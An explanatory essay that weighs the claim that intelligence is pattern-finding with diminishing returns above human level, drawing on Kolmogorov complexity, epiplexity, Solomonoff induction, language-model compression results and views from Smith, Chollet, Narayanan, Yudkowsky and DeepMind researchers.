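# Is Intelligence Pattern-Finding, and How Much Is Left to Find Above Human Level?

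## The claim, its premises and the rival view

Diminishing returns to intelligence is the hypothesis that each further step in intelligence brings a smaller benefit than the last, and that humans are already close to the point where further steps bring little. If it is true, machines far smarter than people would do only slightly better than people at most things that matter. The hypothesis usually rests on the view that intelligence is the ability to find patterns, which are regularities that let someone describe data more briefly than by listing every item, or predict it better. The rival view is that intelligence is a general power to steer events towards a goal, and people who hold this view see no reason why that power should level off near the human level.

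In a July 2026 essay on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith asked why rapid progress in AI had not changed the economy more. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics, and Smith thought it undeniable that machines were improving quickly in every kind of mental work. Yet people still drove to their jobs and sat in front of computers, employment had held up, and productivity growth was decent but not remarkable. One explanation, which Smith takes from the science writer Ruxandra Teslo, is that intelligence is as powerful as people supposed, but governance and other frictions hold back its effects. The more radical explanation is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

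### The argument

Defenders of the radical explanation each stress a different part of it. Put together, the parts make an argument with four premises.

1. To be intelligent is to find patterns.
2. People find patterns roughly in order of accessibility, so later ones cost more or are worth less.
3. Humans, with their tools and institutions, have already found most of the patterns worth having.
4. More intelligence cannot create patterns that are not there.

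The conclusion is that gains from intelligence above the human level are small.

For example, a doctor learning to read chest scans is largely learning patterns, such as which outlines suggest a tumour and which suggest an old scar (premise 1). In her first months she learns to spot broken ribs and large masses, which are common and obvious. Ten years later she is still learning, but the new signs are faint or belong to diseases she will see only a couple of times in her career (premise 2). She also inherits more than a century of radiology, whose textbooks, conferences and software have collected most of the signs that any reader could use (premise 3). Finally, some questions cannot be answered from a scan. If two kinds of growth look identical at the scanner's resolution, no reader can tell them apart from the image alone (premise 4). If all four premises hold, a much more intelligent reader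 would be only slightly better than her.

The investor Clifford Sosin argues for the fourth premise in a passage Smith quotes. He thinks of reasoning as filling the gaps between sparse known facts. In his view, a smarter reasoner fills them faster and better, at least where the subject is well behaved, but "it doesn't produce new facts", which come only from contact with reality.

### How the premises come apart

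None of the four premises follows from the others, and people in this debate accept some while rejecting the rest. Someone who rejects only premise 1 can grant that chest scans hold few undiscovered signs and still expect a great deal from a smarter doctor, because a doctor also has to decide which scan to order, when to operate, and how to talk a frightened patient into treatment.

Only premise 3 places humans on the scale. The other three could all be true of a species that had found a thousandth of the patterns there are to find, because a fixed stock of patterns and the rising difficulty of finding them don't determine how many have been found. The programmer and writer Alex Towell makes roughly this argument in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He grants that there is an upper limit to how efficiently a mind can learn and that humans are near it. But he argues that people can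 hold only about seven items in mind at once, and that a notebook does not help because it stores the items without relating them. A pattern that exists only in the joint behaviour of 500 variables therefore stays out of reach. In the doctor's case, this would be a sign made of hundreds of tiny differences in texture, none of which means anything on its own.

Under premise 3, humans already have most of the patterns worth having, but "most" may refer to their number rather than their total value. Radiologists could know nine tenths of the useful signs and still be missing the one that reveals lung cancer two years earlier, and that sign could be worth more than all the others. Premise 2, on the order in which patterns are found, is still needed to make it unlikely that such a valuable pattern remains.

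Whether to accept premise 4 depends largely on what "there" means. A cleverer doctor cannot find information that the image does not contain, but she might design a better scanner or think of a blood test that separates the two growths. These possibilities are grounds for rejecting the premise if "there" means the data at hand, but someone who takes it to mean the patient's body can accept the premise and still expect many new discoveries.

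### Who accepts what

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, holds the view closest to the conclusion, though he would amend the first premise. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet 2019) treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into skill. In posts from March 2026 that Smith quotes, Chollet adds that this efficiency has an upper bound, that smart people have not quite reached it, and that people can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, from external tools.

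Smith accepts premises 1 and 4, since he thinks of intelligence as the ability to extract information from data that hold only a limited amount. He leaves premise 3 open, and suspects that it holds for some tasks but not others. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman when discussing mathematics but like a fairly smart ordinary man when discussing where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody could be much better than that at choosing lunch. He counters premise 3 with what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for a person to intuit or explain but within reach of a machine. By September 2026, in a preface to Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he expected AI to be strongly superhuman in most or all dimensions before long, but was agnostic about a sudden explosion.

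The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor judge the claim separately for each task. On a podcast of the EFF, a digital rights group, Narayanan said that people who expect superintelligence very soon tend to think most real tasks are like chess, where machines matched humans and then surpassed them. He and Kapoor think few tasks are like that. For many other tasks they accept premises 3 and 4, because much of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that no predictor could remove it. They have also committed to two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. A reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes both predictions in full.

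Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the rival view, rejects premise 1 as only half the story and premise 3 almost entirely. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. A doctor who reads a scan perfectly, for example, has done only the predicting. This view allows for tasks with limited room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses, where no mind can beat perfect play. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a page from a reference work on AI safety that Yudkowsky largely wrote, describes one mark of a powerful agent as performance that is "strongly superhuman, or else at least optimal".

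Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a position between these in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They accept premise 4 in a broad form, listing limits on any intelligence, such as the speed of light and the finite precision of measurements. They also accept premise 2 for research, where easy results tend to be found first. But they think it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count, and they expect any ceiling to come from limits on computing power. They allow for one other kind of plateau, in which a system that learns mainly from human writing may inherit human concepts and be unable to form new ones. A single system could then stall near the human level with many patterns still unfound.

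### One doctor or a whole hospital

Some of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "human". Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as matching a median individual on most mental tasks. Their superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because an unrestricted team could in principle build a superintelligence first and use it to solve the problem.

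Those yardsticks are far apart. A machine that reads scans better than one tired radiologist has surpassed an individual, but her hospital also has a second reader, a weekly meeting on hard cases, biopsy results that expose her mistakes, and a research literature. Premise 3 is about humans "with their tools and institutions", so the machine should be compared with the hospital, and beating the lone radiologist does not refute the premise. Narayanan and Kapoor also use the stricter yardstick, particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. "Human level", without further qualification, is best kept for a capable individual, which is already a higher bar than the median.

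Machines can also work as individuals or as organisations. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system can be copied exactly, memories included, and that the copies can pool what they learn. A thousand copies of an average scan reader could cover every hospital in a country overnight, and by morning each could be using what all the others had learned. Smith gives this kind of replication as one reason to expect large economic gains even if Chollet is right. Another is that a machine with enough sensors might collect the unwritten know-how scattered among a firm's employees. Neither gain requires an AI more intelligent than a person. So even if the argument's conclusion about intelligence is true, it doesn't limit what AI as a whole can do. Someone who counts the collective's performance as its intelligence will distinguish between intelligence and what AI can do differently.

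### Three meanings of "returns"

"Diminishing returns" can refer to three different quantities. The doctor's returns might be the number of new signs she learns per month of study. They might be the improvement in her diagnoses that each new sign brings. Or they might be the good that each improvement does for patients. The benefit of a month's study is the product of the three:

*benefit per month = (signs per month) × (improvement per sign) × (benefit per improvement)*

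We can therefore conclude little from a fall in one factor without knowing how the others are changing. Premise 2's phrase "cost more or are worth less" covers more than one factor, and people easily switch between its two halves. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, does so in a September 2026 column, *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence*. He argues that people apply intelligence first where feedback is fastest and clearest, as in mathematics and coding, so the remaining problems are ones "where it's worth less". That is a claim about value, but almost at once he adds a claim about effort, that the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more.

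The usual unit for measuring improvement in prediction is the bit, the information gained when the possibilities are cut in half. If eight diagnoses are equally likely before a doctor looks at a scan, a sign that rules out four of them gives her one bit, and she needs three bits to identify the right one. Bits can also be used to score predictions. If she gave probability *p* to the diagnosis that turns out to be right, her surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, which is zero if *p* was 1, one if it was 1/2, and three if it was 1/8. Yudkowsky and Soares note that developers train AI models with a logarithmic score of this kind.

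Progress measured in bits can look quite different from progress measured in accuracy. Raising the probability of the correct diagnosis from 1% to 2% gains one bit, the same as raising it from 50% to 100%, though the first step would barely change a hospital's accuracy figures. Near the top, a small gain in bits can bring a large practical improvement. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question, tumour or no tumour, correctly 90% of the time and always states that degree of confidence. Her average surprise is about 0.47 bits per scan, which is the most that any improvement could gain her. If her accuracy and stated confidence both rise to 99%, her surprise falls to about 0.08 bits. This gain of 0.39 bits corresponds to nine percentage points of accuracy and a tenfold cut in mistakes. If a course of treatment depends on ten such readings all being right, and errors are independent, the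 chance that all ten are right rises from 35% to 90%.

Which of these figures matters depends on what the prediction is for. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander roughly guessed how good the best possible AI forecaster might be. Where a prediction market stood at 50% on an event that was in fact going to happen, his hypothetical forecasters would on average say between 54% and 62%. Alexander calls this disappointing but would still be excited to have it, because he usually knows roughly how likely something is and consults a market to learn whether the figure is nearer 55% or 75%. In the discussion of *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor suggests that value might even jump, because the first minds able to solve problems of a new level of difficulty will probably find many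 easy wins that nobody could reach before.

Large gains in prediction can also change less than people expect. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would obviously outdo them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. He has since withdrawn the forecast. Staff numbers are a poor measure of how patients fare, so patients may still have benefited greatly. Software is a closer comparison. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. He says they ship products moderately faster, but that it remains unclear how much better off the users are.

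## What counts as a pattern, and for whom

Premises 2, 3 and 4 treat patterns as a stock. According to these premises, people draw on the accessible patterns first and have already used most of the ones worth having, and no amount of intelligence adds to the stock. Whether anyone could measure it depends on what a pattern is.

### A description shorter than the data

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the item-by-item list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He illustrates this with six pictures, each a grid of 900 black and white dots. One program made all six by printing five black bars and adding noise, more in some pictures than in others. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. If the picture is nearly clean, a shorter description can give the rule for the bars and list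 the few dots that break it. More noise means more exceptions, and in the noisiest picture the rule plus its exceptions is no shorter than the full list.

We can't compress the noisiest picture just by naming it F and sending that single letter, because a naming system has to work for every possible picture. There are 2^900 of them, so a typical name would be about as long as the list of dots.

Two people can find different patterns in the same data and both be right. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses the simple bar rule and accepts a high error rate. Brown has noticed some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works much harder on each prediction. Both beat chance, and Jones may earn more because he has time to place more bets.

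The AI researcher Ben Goertzel builds the cost of that work into his definition. A pattern is "a representation as something simpler", as Goertzel puts it in *Intelligence, Mind* (2002). His formal version, in Goertzel's *Measuring Static Complexity* (1992), takes a program *y* and some data *z* that together produce an object *x*. The pair is a pattern in *x* if

*a*|*y*| + *b*|*z*| + *c* × *C*(*y*, *z*) < |*x*|

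Here the bars stand for length, *C* is the number of steps the program takes to run, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights. One of his examples is 1000110001100011000110001, which is 10001 written five times. A machine that can only substitute one sequence for another can produce it from 11111 and an instruction to replace each 1 with 10001. The instruction takes 11 symbols and the data take 5, for a total of 16. This is less than the string's 25 symbols, so it is a pattern. If each of the five substitutions also adds one unit, the total rises to 21 and the pattern saves less. If each adds two, the total is 26, so this would no longer be a pattern in the same string.

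In *Patterns and intelligence* (2002), part of a mailing-list exchange with Goertzel, Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation matters more than brevity. He defined a pattern in something as a useful approximation of it that takes less computation. He compared the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, a computer of roughly equal strength. Deep Blue's method was far simpler, so judged by simplicity it had the stronger chess pattern. But Kasparov considered only about two positions a second to Deep Blue's many millions, which made his patterns much stronger in terms of computation saved. Goertzel answered that simplicity can include running time, which his 1992 formula supports. In a follow-up, *Re: definitions of pattern* (2002), Yudkowsky wrote that they still differed over the word "useful", which he thinks makes sense only for a system with a goal.

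### Four strings of a million bits

Kolmogorov complexity gives "the shortest description" an exact meaning. The complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. Changing the programming language changes *K* by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. That difference matters little for long strings. The examples that follow are four strings, each a million bits long.

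- The alternating string is 010101 and so on. A program that prints "01" half a million times needs perhaps a few hundred bits.
- The pi string is the first million binary digits of pi. A reader who did not recognise it would see no order in it, but a program of a few thousand bits can calculate it.
- The coin string records a million tosses of a fair coin. *K* is almost certainly about a million, because there are too few short programs to go round. At most one string in 1,024 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself.
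- The generator string comes from a secure pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks like coin tosses. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. If the seed has 256 bits and the program about 10,000, *K* is at most about 1% of the string's length.

By Dennett's definition, the generator string contains a real and very strong pattern, but nobody without the seed has a practical way to find it. There are 2^256 possible seeds, or about 10^77. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^41 times the age of the universe to try them all. The search takes this long because a searcher can't tell when a guess is nearly right. If he could confirm the seed one bit at a time, 512 guesses would be more than enough. Yudkowsky's follow-up gives the general rule that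 the numbers of guesses needed for the two halves of a search add up if the searcher can recognise the halfway point as progress, and otherwise multiply.

"Looks like coin tosses" means, precisely, that no efficient test can tell the output from real coin tosses by more than a negligible margin. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Equivalently, no efficient method predicts the next bit noticeably better than guessing.

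Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They cannot exist if P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check, because it can quickly check a guessed seed. Whether P = NP was still an open question in late November 2026, according to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), and no AI had publicly broken any widely used encryption. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was nevertheless "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back major cryptographic results.

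### Why nobody can prove that the search is over

No program can calculate *K* for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to calculate *K* for each string in order and print the first one whose *K* is above a million. The second program would need only the first one and a few extra lines, say 50,000 bits in all. But no program that short can print a string whose *K* is above a million, so the first program cannot exist.

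Running every short program does not get round this, because some programs never stop and no general method identifies all of them. Compressing a string proves that its *K* is at most some figure, but failing to compress it doesn't prove that no shorter program exists. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found an even stricter limit, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues describe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). For any given formal system, there is a number *L* such that the system cannot be used to prove that any particular string has a *K* above *L*, even though nearly all long strings do. *L* is often no more than a few thousand. So even for the coin string, nobody could prove that every program that prints it is longer than 10,000 bits.

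Premise 3 therefore cannot rest on a proof that some large body of data has no patterns left. Its defenders need evidence about what further searching finds, or about the process that produced the data. For example, we believe the coin string is patternless because we know how coin flips work.

### The same data, different observers

How many patterns remain in the generator string depends on the observer's data and computing power, so the question has no useful answer until someone specifies both. Someone who has the seed can predict every bit. Without the seed, an observer with limited computing time can find no pattern, and even a mind a million times faster than a person would still be guessing. A searcher with unlimited time could try all the seeds and compress the string to 1% of its length.

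*K* in a sense measures how much order a string has, and it hardly depends on the observer, so one could argue that it is the true answer. But nobody can calculate it in general, and it has no bearing on what any feasible mind would gain. Dennett's own account supports both sides. He counts patterns that nobody can describe, but he also finds an "indiscernible pattern" self-contradictory, because a pattern is by definition something that an observer might recognise.

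Stronger searchers sometimes find patterns that people had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers at the AI company found with one of its models. The first significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and The Hacker News (2026) traces it to a symmetry hidden in the scheme's mathematical structure. The second is a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. But it covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling and still needs an impractical amount of chosen data.

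These cases should make both sides of the debate more cautious. A better-equipped observer may find order in data where people see none, so human failure is weak evidence for premise 3. But hidden order is no use to a superintelligence that cannot find it either. Order in most natural data is probably easier to find than order in the generator string, since nobody designed the data to hide their origin and a partial pattern often points towards a better one.

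### Separating structure from noise

*K* is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. It is highest for strings like the coin string, where there is nothing to learn except that they are random. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure only the structured part of a description.

Moshe Koppel's measure, sophistication, splits a string's shortest description into a program, which captures the structure, and the data it needs, which capture the accidental details. The string's sophistication is the length of the program. Cosma Shalizi writes in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, "to model coin tossing, toss a coin", and the program for the coin string is similarly simple. It amounts to "print what follows", so the string's sophistication is close to zero.

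Goertzel objects that a trivial difference in total length can decide an object's sophistication. Suppose one description has a 50-bit program and 300 bits of data, and another has a 250-bit program and 110 bits of data. The first is ten bits shorter overall, so the sophistication is 50, and the much richer program is ignored.

Charles Bennett proposed measuring time instead. The logical depth of a string is the time its shortest program takes to run. The coin string is shallow, because a program can simply print it, while the pi string is deeper. Bennett wanted to capture the sense in which a living organism is more complex than a random sequence. Goertzel similarly objects that if a 999-bit program takes ten years to produce a string and a 1,000-bit program takes ten minutes, the string's depth is ten years. Versions of the definition that allow nearly shortest programs avoid this problem.

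The generator string is simple by both measures because a short program produces it quickly, but it is noise to any real learner.

### Structure for a limited learner

Finzi and colleagues' own measure, epiplexity, is meant for learners with limited computing power. They take a source of data *X* and consider only programs that can assign probabilities to its outputs within a time limit. From these they choose the program *P* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

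|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average surprise that remains when someone uses the program to predict the data. For the winning program, the first term is called epiplexity and the second is called time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is like the size of the best rulebook the learner has time to use, and time-bounded entropy is like the length of the corrections.

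They prove that, for a secure generator with an unknown seed and *n* bits of output, the time-bounded entropy lies between *n* − 2 − *n*ε and *n* + *c*, and the epiplexity is at most *c* + *n*ε. Here *c* is a constant and ε is the negligible advantage an efficient test might have over guessing. The output is therefore almost all noise to an efficient learner. The four strings compare roughly as follows.

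| String | Shortest program | Noise for a feasible learner | Structure for a feasible learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | hundreds of bits | almost none | hundreds of bits |
| Pi | thousands of bits | almost none | thousands of bits |
| Coin | about a million bits | about a million bits | almost none |
| Generator, seed unknown | about 10,000 bits | about a million bits | almost none |

The definition limits the time for running the program but doesn't count the resources needed to find it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) therefore treats epiplexity as the structure available in principle and studies the resources needed for learning separately.

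Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. As a network learns, its prediction loss falls. The area between the loss curve and its final level is a rough estimate of the structure the network has absorbed. The researchers also use a slower, more rigorous method, in which one network learns from another's output. The rough estimates are usually several times higher, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

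Their simplest experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that are either on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and its two neighbours', so there are only 256 possible rules, and eight bits can specify any of them. The networks were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They learned rule 15, which is periodic, almost immediately, but made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving slowly on rule 54 and learned a lot of structure. So three equally short rules produced very different amounts of learnable pattern.

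With rule 54, the amount of structure also depended on the learner's computing power. Networks with too little computing power to apply the rule step by step had to learn shortcuts, such as how the moving shapes in the automaton travel and collide. With more computing power they learned more of these, until a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better. Estimated epiplexity then dropped abruptly, probably because this network had learned the short rule itself and no longer needed the shortcuts. A stronger mind may therefore need fewer patterns than a weaker one, which is another reason not to treat patterns as a fixed stock. However, Finzi and colleagues consider this drop unusual and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data.

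A learner can also extract structure that the maker of the data never used. A mystery writer can choose the killer first and then plant the clues, while a reader who wants to predict the killer's name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a small version of this from random sequences of eight symbols. They gave networks part of the table of probabilities that governed each sequence and hid the rest. The networks learned to infer the missing part from the sequence, although the program that generated the data made no such inferences. This is relevant to the plateau that Genewein and colleagues consider possible, in which systems trained on human writing remain limited to human concepts. Training on human data doesn't by itself impose that limit, though this toy task is much simpler than forming a new scientific concept.

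Premise 4 also looks different for a limited learner. In classical information theory, calculation cannot add information to existing data. Yet AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman at chess using only the rules and games against itself. An observer with unlimited computing power would have learned nothing from those games, because it could already answer every question about chess from the rules. For any real player, the calculation revealed structure that was previously inaccessible.

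The estimates for natural data give the sceptics more support. With equal computing power, networks found the most structure in web text, less in chess games and least in small images, where over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail. Finzi and colleagues also calculate that the structure a learner can extract from a fixed data set approaches a ceiling as computing power grows, and raising that ceiling takes more data. This supports premise 4 if "there" means the data at hand and if loss keeps following the curves researchers have fitted to past training runs.

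A network that learns more structure does not always perform better. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games in two formats, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict, but networks trained that way learned more structure. After further training, they were clearly better than the other networks at judging which side had the better position, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

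### When a pattern is exploitable

To gain from a pattern, a system must be able to detect it, carry out the computation it requires, and act on the result. Any two of these conditions can hold without the third.

The pattern in the generator string is too hard to detect, even though a short, fast program produces the string. If an online casino used the string to shuffle cards, the pattern would be valuable to a gambler, but the gambler would have no feasible way to find the seed.

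An exact physical simulation of human behaviour would need too much computing to be practical. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a program much simpler than today's models might predict natural data by simulating the basic laws of physics, but that it would probably need more computing than any physically possible observer could have. Physicists already know many of the relevant laws, so the main obstacle is computing rather than detecting the pattern. Often a pattern that needs far less computing can predict most of the behaviour. Dennett points out that anyone can predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at him, while nobody could predict this by tracing the light into his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

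In financial markets, investors often can't profit from a pattern they have found. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) distinguishes between structure that an investor can learn and structure that is still profitable after accounting for trading costs and limits on how much money a strategy can absorb. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a share will rise by 0.05% on average the next day, but buying and selling it costs 0.1%. A trader who acts on the prediction will lose money on average. If the trading cost falls to 0.02%, the same pattern becomes profitable, at least until other traders find it, even though nobody has learned anything new about the share.

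## Intelligence as prediction and compression

The view that intelligence is pattern-finding (premise 1) is appealing largely because so many skills depend on prediction. A chess player chooses a move by predicting the replies, and a doctor chooses a treatment by predicting how the patient will respond. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that a short explanation of the past usually captures some repeating regularity, which also helps to predict the future. Any system with goals therefore has a reason to compress its experience. Newton's law of gravity takes one line to write down but shortens the description of every falling apple. Einstein's theory allowed further compression by accounting for cases that Newton's law got slightly wrong.

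This idea can be stated exactly. Predicting well and compressing well are the same task, and in theory one prediction method can find every pattern a computer program can express.

### Turning forecasts into short files

Suppose a weather station reports each day as dry or wet. At one bit per day, eight days take eight bits. Now suppose the station and the receiver share a forecaster that gives dry weather a probability of 7/8 every day. A method called arithmetic coding can use these forecasts to shorten the message.

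The station starts with the interval from 0 to 1. Each day it splits the interval in proportion to the forecast probabilities, with "dry" as the lower part, and keeps the part that matches the actual weather. After seven dry days, the interval runs from 0 to about 0.3927. Rain on the eighth day leaves only the top eighth, from about 0.3436 to 0.3927. Every binary fraction that begins 0.01011 lies inside this interval, so the five bits 01011 are enough to describe all eight days. The receiver uses the same forecaster to make the same splits and recovers the weather from the bits.

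A better forecaster shortens the message further. Suppose the sender and receiver can both see that the air pressure is falling, and the forecaster raises the chance of rain on the last day to 1/2. The final interval is then four times as wide, and the three bits 010 are enough to encode it. In general, the message is less than two bits longer than the forecaster's total surprise, which is about 4.3 bits with the earlier forecast and 2.3 with the better one.

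Any compressor can serve as a forecaster. If adding a dry day to a weather record makes the compressed file one bit longer, and adding a wet day makes it three bits longer, those lengths imply odds of four to one in favor of dry weather. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves a formal version of this equivalence for language models and a class of compressors it calls monotone. Training a language model to lower its prediction loss therefore also trains it to compress text.

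### Language models as compressors

The Hutter Prize, which rewards people for compressing a fixed file of Wikipedia text, rests on the idea that better compression requires more intelligence. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested how well existing language models, paired with arithmetic coding, compress a gigabyte each of text, images and speech in chunks of 2,048 bytes. The largest model, Chinchilla, was trained mainly on text. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, using figures from a later review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026).

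| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general) | 48.1% | 68.6% | 38.5% |
| PNG (made for images) | 80.6% | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 88.9% | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed images and speech better than programs designed for them. But splitting the data into small chunks put the older programs at a disadvantage, since gzip can compress text to 32% of its original size when it works through the whole file. The comparison also leaves out the size of the model. With 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and anyone decompressing the file would need a copy.

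*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) looked for models small enough to compete at compression even when their own size is added to that of the compressed data. It found some with up to 20 million parameters, but these did well only on the kinds of data they had been trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data seems to appear between that size and a billion parameters.

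Genewein and colleagues' review explains this ability as a by-product of training on many different sources. Because the model isn't told which source the data comes from, it has to infer the source from the data so far, and the best way to do that is to apply Bayes' rule. Researchers have checked this in cases simple enough to calculate exactly. Networks trained on sequences from coins with different biases made the same predictions as an exact Bayesian calculation, and their internal states tracked the numbers of heads and tails.

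Models that compress better also tend to be more capable. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that models' scores on standard tests rise almost in a straight line as their compression improves. We would expect this if intelligence is pattern-finding, although larger models with more training would probably improve on both measures either way. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) extends the measure to whole systems with tools, search and automatic checks, all of which can reduce the extra information a system needs to reproduce an acceptable answer.

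### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that takes every computable pattern into account. It works as follows.

1. The hypotheses are all the programs that could generate the data, including programs that only assign probabilities.
2. A program that is *l* bits long starts with a weight of 2^−*l*, so each extra bit halves its weight.
3. After each observation, the predictor multiplies every program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that observation. This is Bayes' rule, apart from rescaling the weights so that they add up to one.
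4. The forecast is the average of all the programs' forecasts, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose for simplicity that there are only three programs, with made-up lengths, and that the data so far are 0101010101.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Probability of the data | New weight before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/1,024 | 1/32,768 |
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 1/1,024 |
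| Alternate for ten digits, then print only 1s | 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 1 | 1/1,048,576 |

The coin began with 32 times the weight of simple alternation, but after ten digits simple alternation has 32 times the weight of the coin. The third program also fits the data perfectly, but its weight is low because it is long. Together the three programs give a probability of about 98% that the next digit is 0. If a run of 1s follows instead, the first 1 rules out simple alternation, and after five 1s the third program has the same weight as the coin.

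### A limit on total error

If a program can generate the true process, that program is among Solomonoff's hypotheses. If the shortest such program is *K* bits long, its starting weight is about 2^−*K*, so the weighted average gives the data at least about 2^−*K* times the probability that the true process gives them. Solomonoff's predictor therefore accumulates at most about *K* bits more surprise than someone who knows the true process, however long the sequence runs.

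The bound on squared error follows from this. At each step, take the gap between the predicted probability of the next bit and its true probability, and square it. The squared gap is at most ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, times the extra surprise in bits. As Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states the result:

*total expected squared error* < ½ ln 2 × *K* ≈ 0.35 *K*

For a process with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 347. On average, the predictor could be wrong by 0.5 about 1,400 times, or by 0.1 about 35,000 times, over an infinite future. Over a billion predictions, its typical error would be below 0.0006. If the process is deterministic, someone who always says 50% would accumulate a total squared error of 250 million over the same billion predictions.

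In any fixed computable world, then, an ideal learner can gain only a finite amount more from better prediction. This formalizes the idea that patterns run out. However, the bound compares the ideal learner with perfect knowledge, so it does not show that humans have little left to gain. A person who never finds a pattern predicts worse at every step because of it, and the total extra error grows without limit.

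Whether the total error is finite also depends on how one counts errors. If the 1,000-bit process is deterministic, the expected number of wrong guesses is at most about 693, plus a constant. In a noisy world, Hutter's guarantee is weaker. If someone who knows the process would make a million mistakes, Solomonoff's predictor may make up to 38,000 more. At a hundred million unavoidable mistakes, the limit on extra ones is about 373,000. The limit keeps growing as unavoidable mistakes accumulate, though it becomes a much smaller share of them.

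### What the bound leaves out

The most important thing this account leaves out is how much computation prediction takes. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because it would have to deal with infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. The generator string has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, so the ideal predictor's total squared error over the million bits would be at most about 3,500. A feasible predictor without the seed can do no better than assign 50% to each bit, for a total squared error of 250,000. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that efficient prediction would be possible if there were an efficient way to estimate a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity. The existence of secure generators would rule out efficient estimation.

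For problems with checkable answers, such as finding a proof, learning mostly saves time. Achille and Soatto (2026), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, start from an old result that a general solver can match the best specialised program for a task but may take up to 2^*l* times as long, where *l* is the program's length in bits. If *l* is 40 and the specialised program takes one second, the general solver may need about 35,000 years. If experience with related problems lets the solver describe the same program in 10 bits, that time falls to about 17 minutes.

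Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of this speed-up cannot exceed the complexity of the process that generates the tasks. For a 1,000-bit process, the limit is a speed-up of 2^1000. So a limit that looks low in terms of prediction errors can still allow a speed-up far too large to reach.

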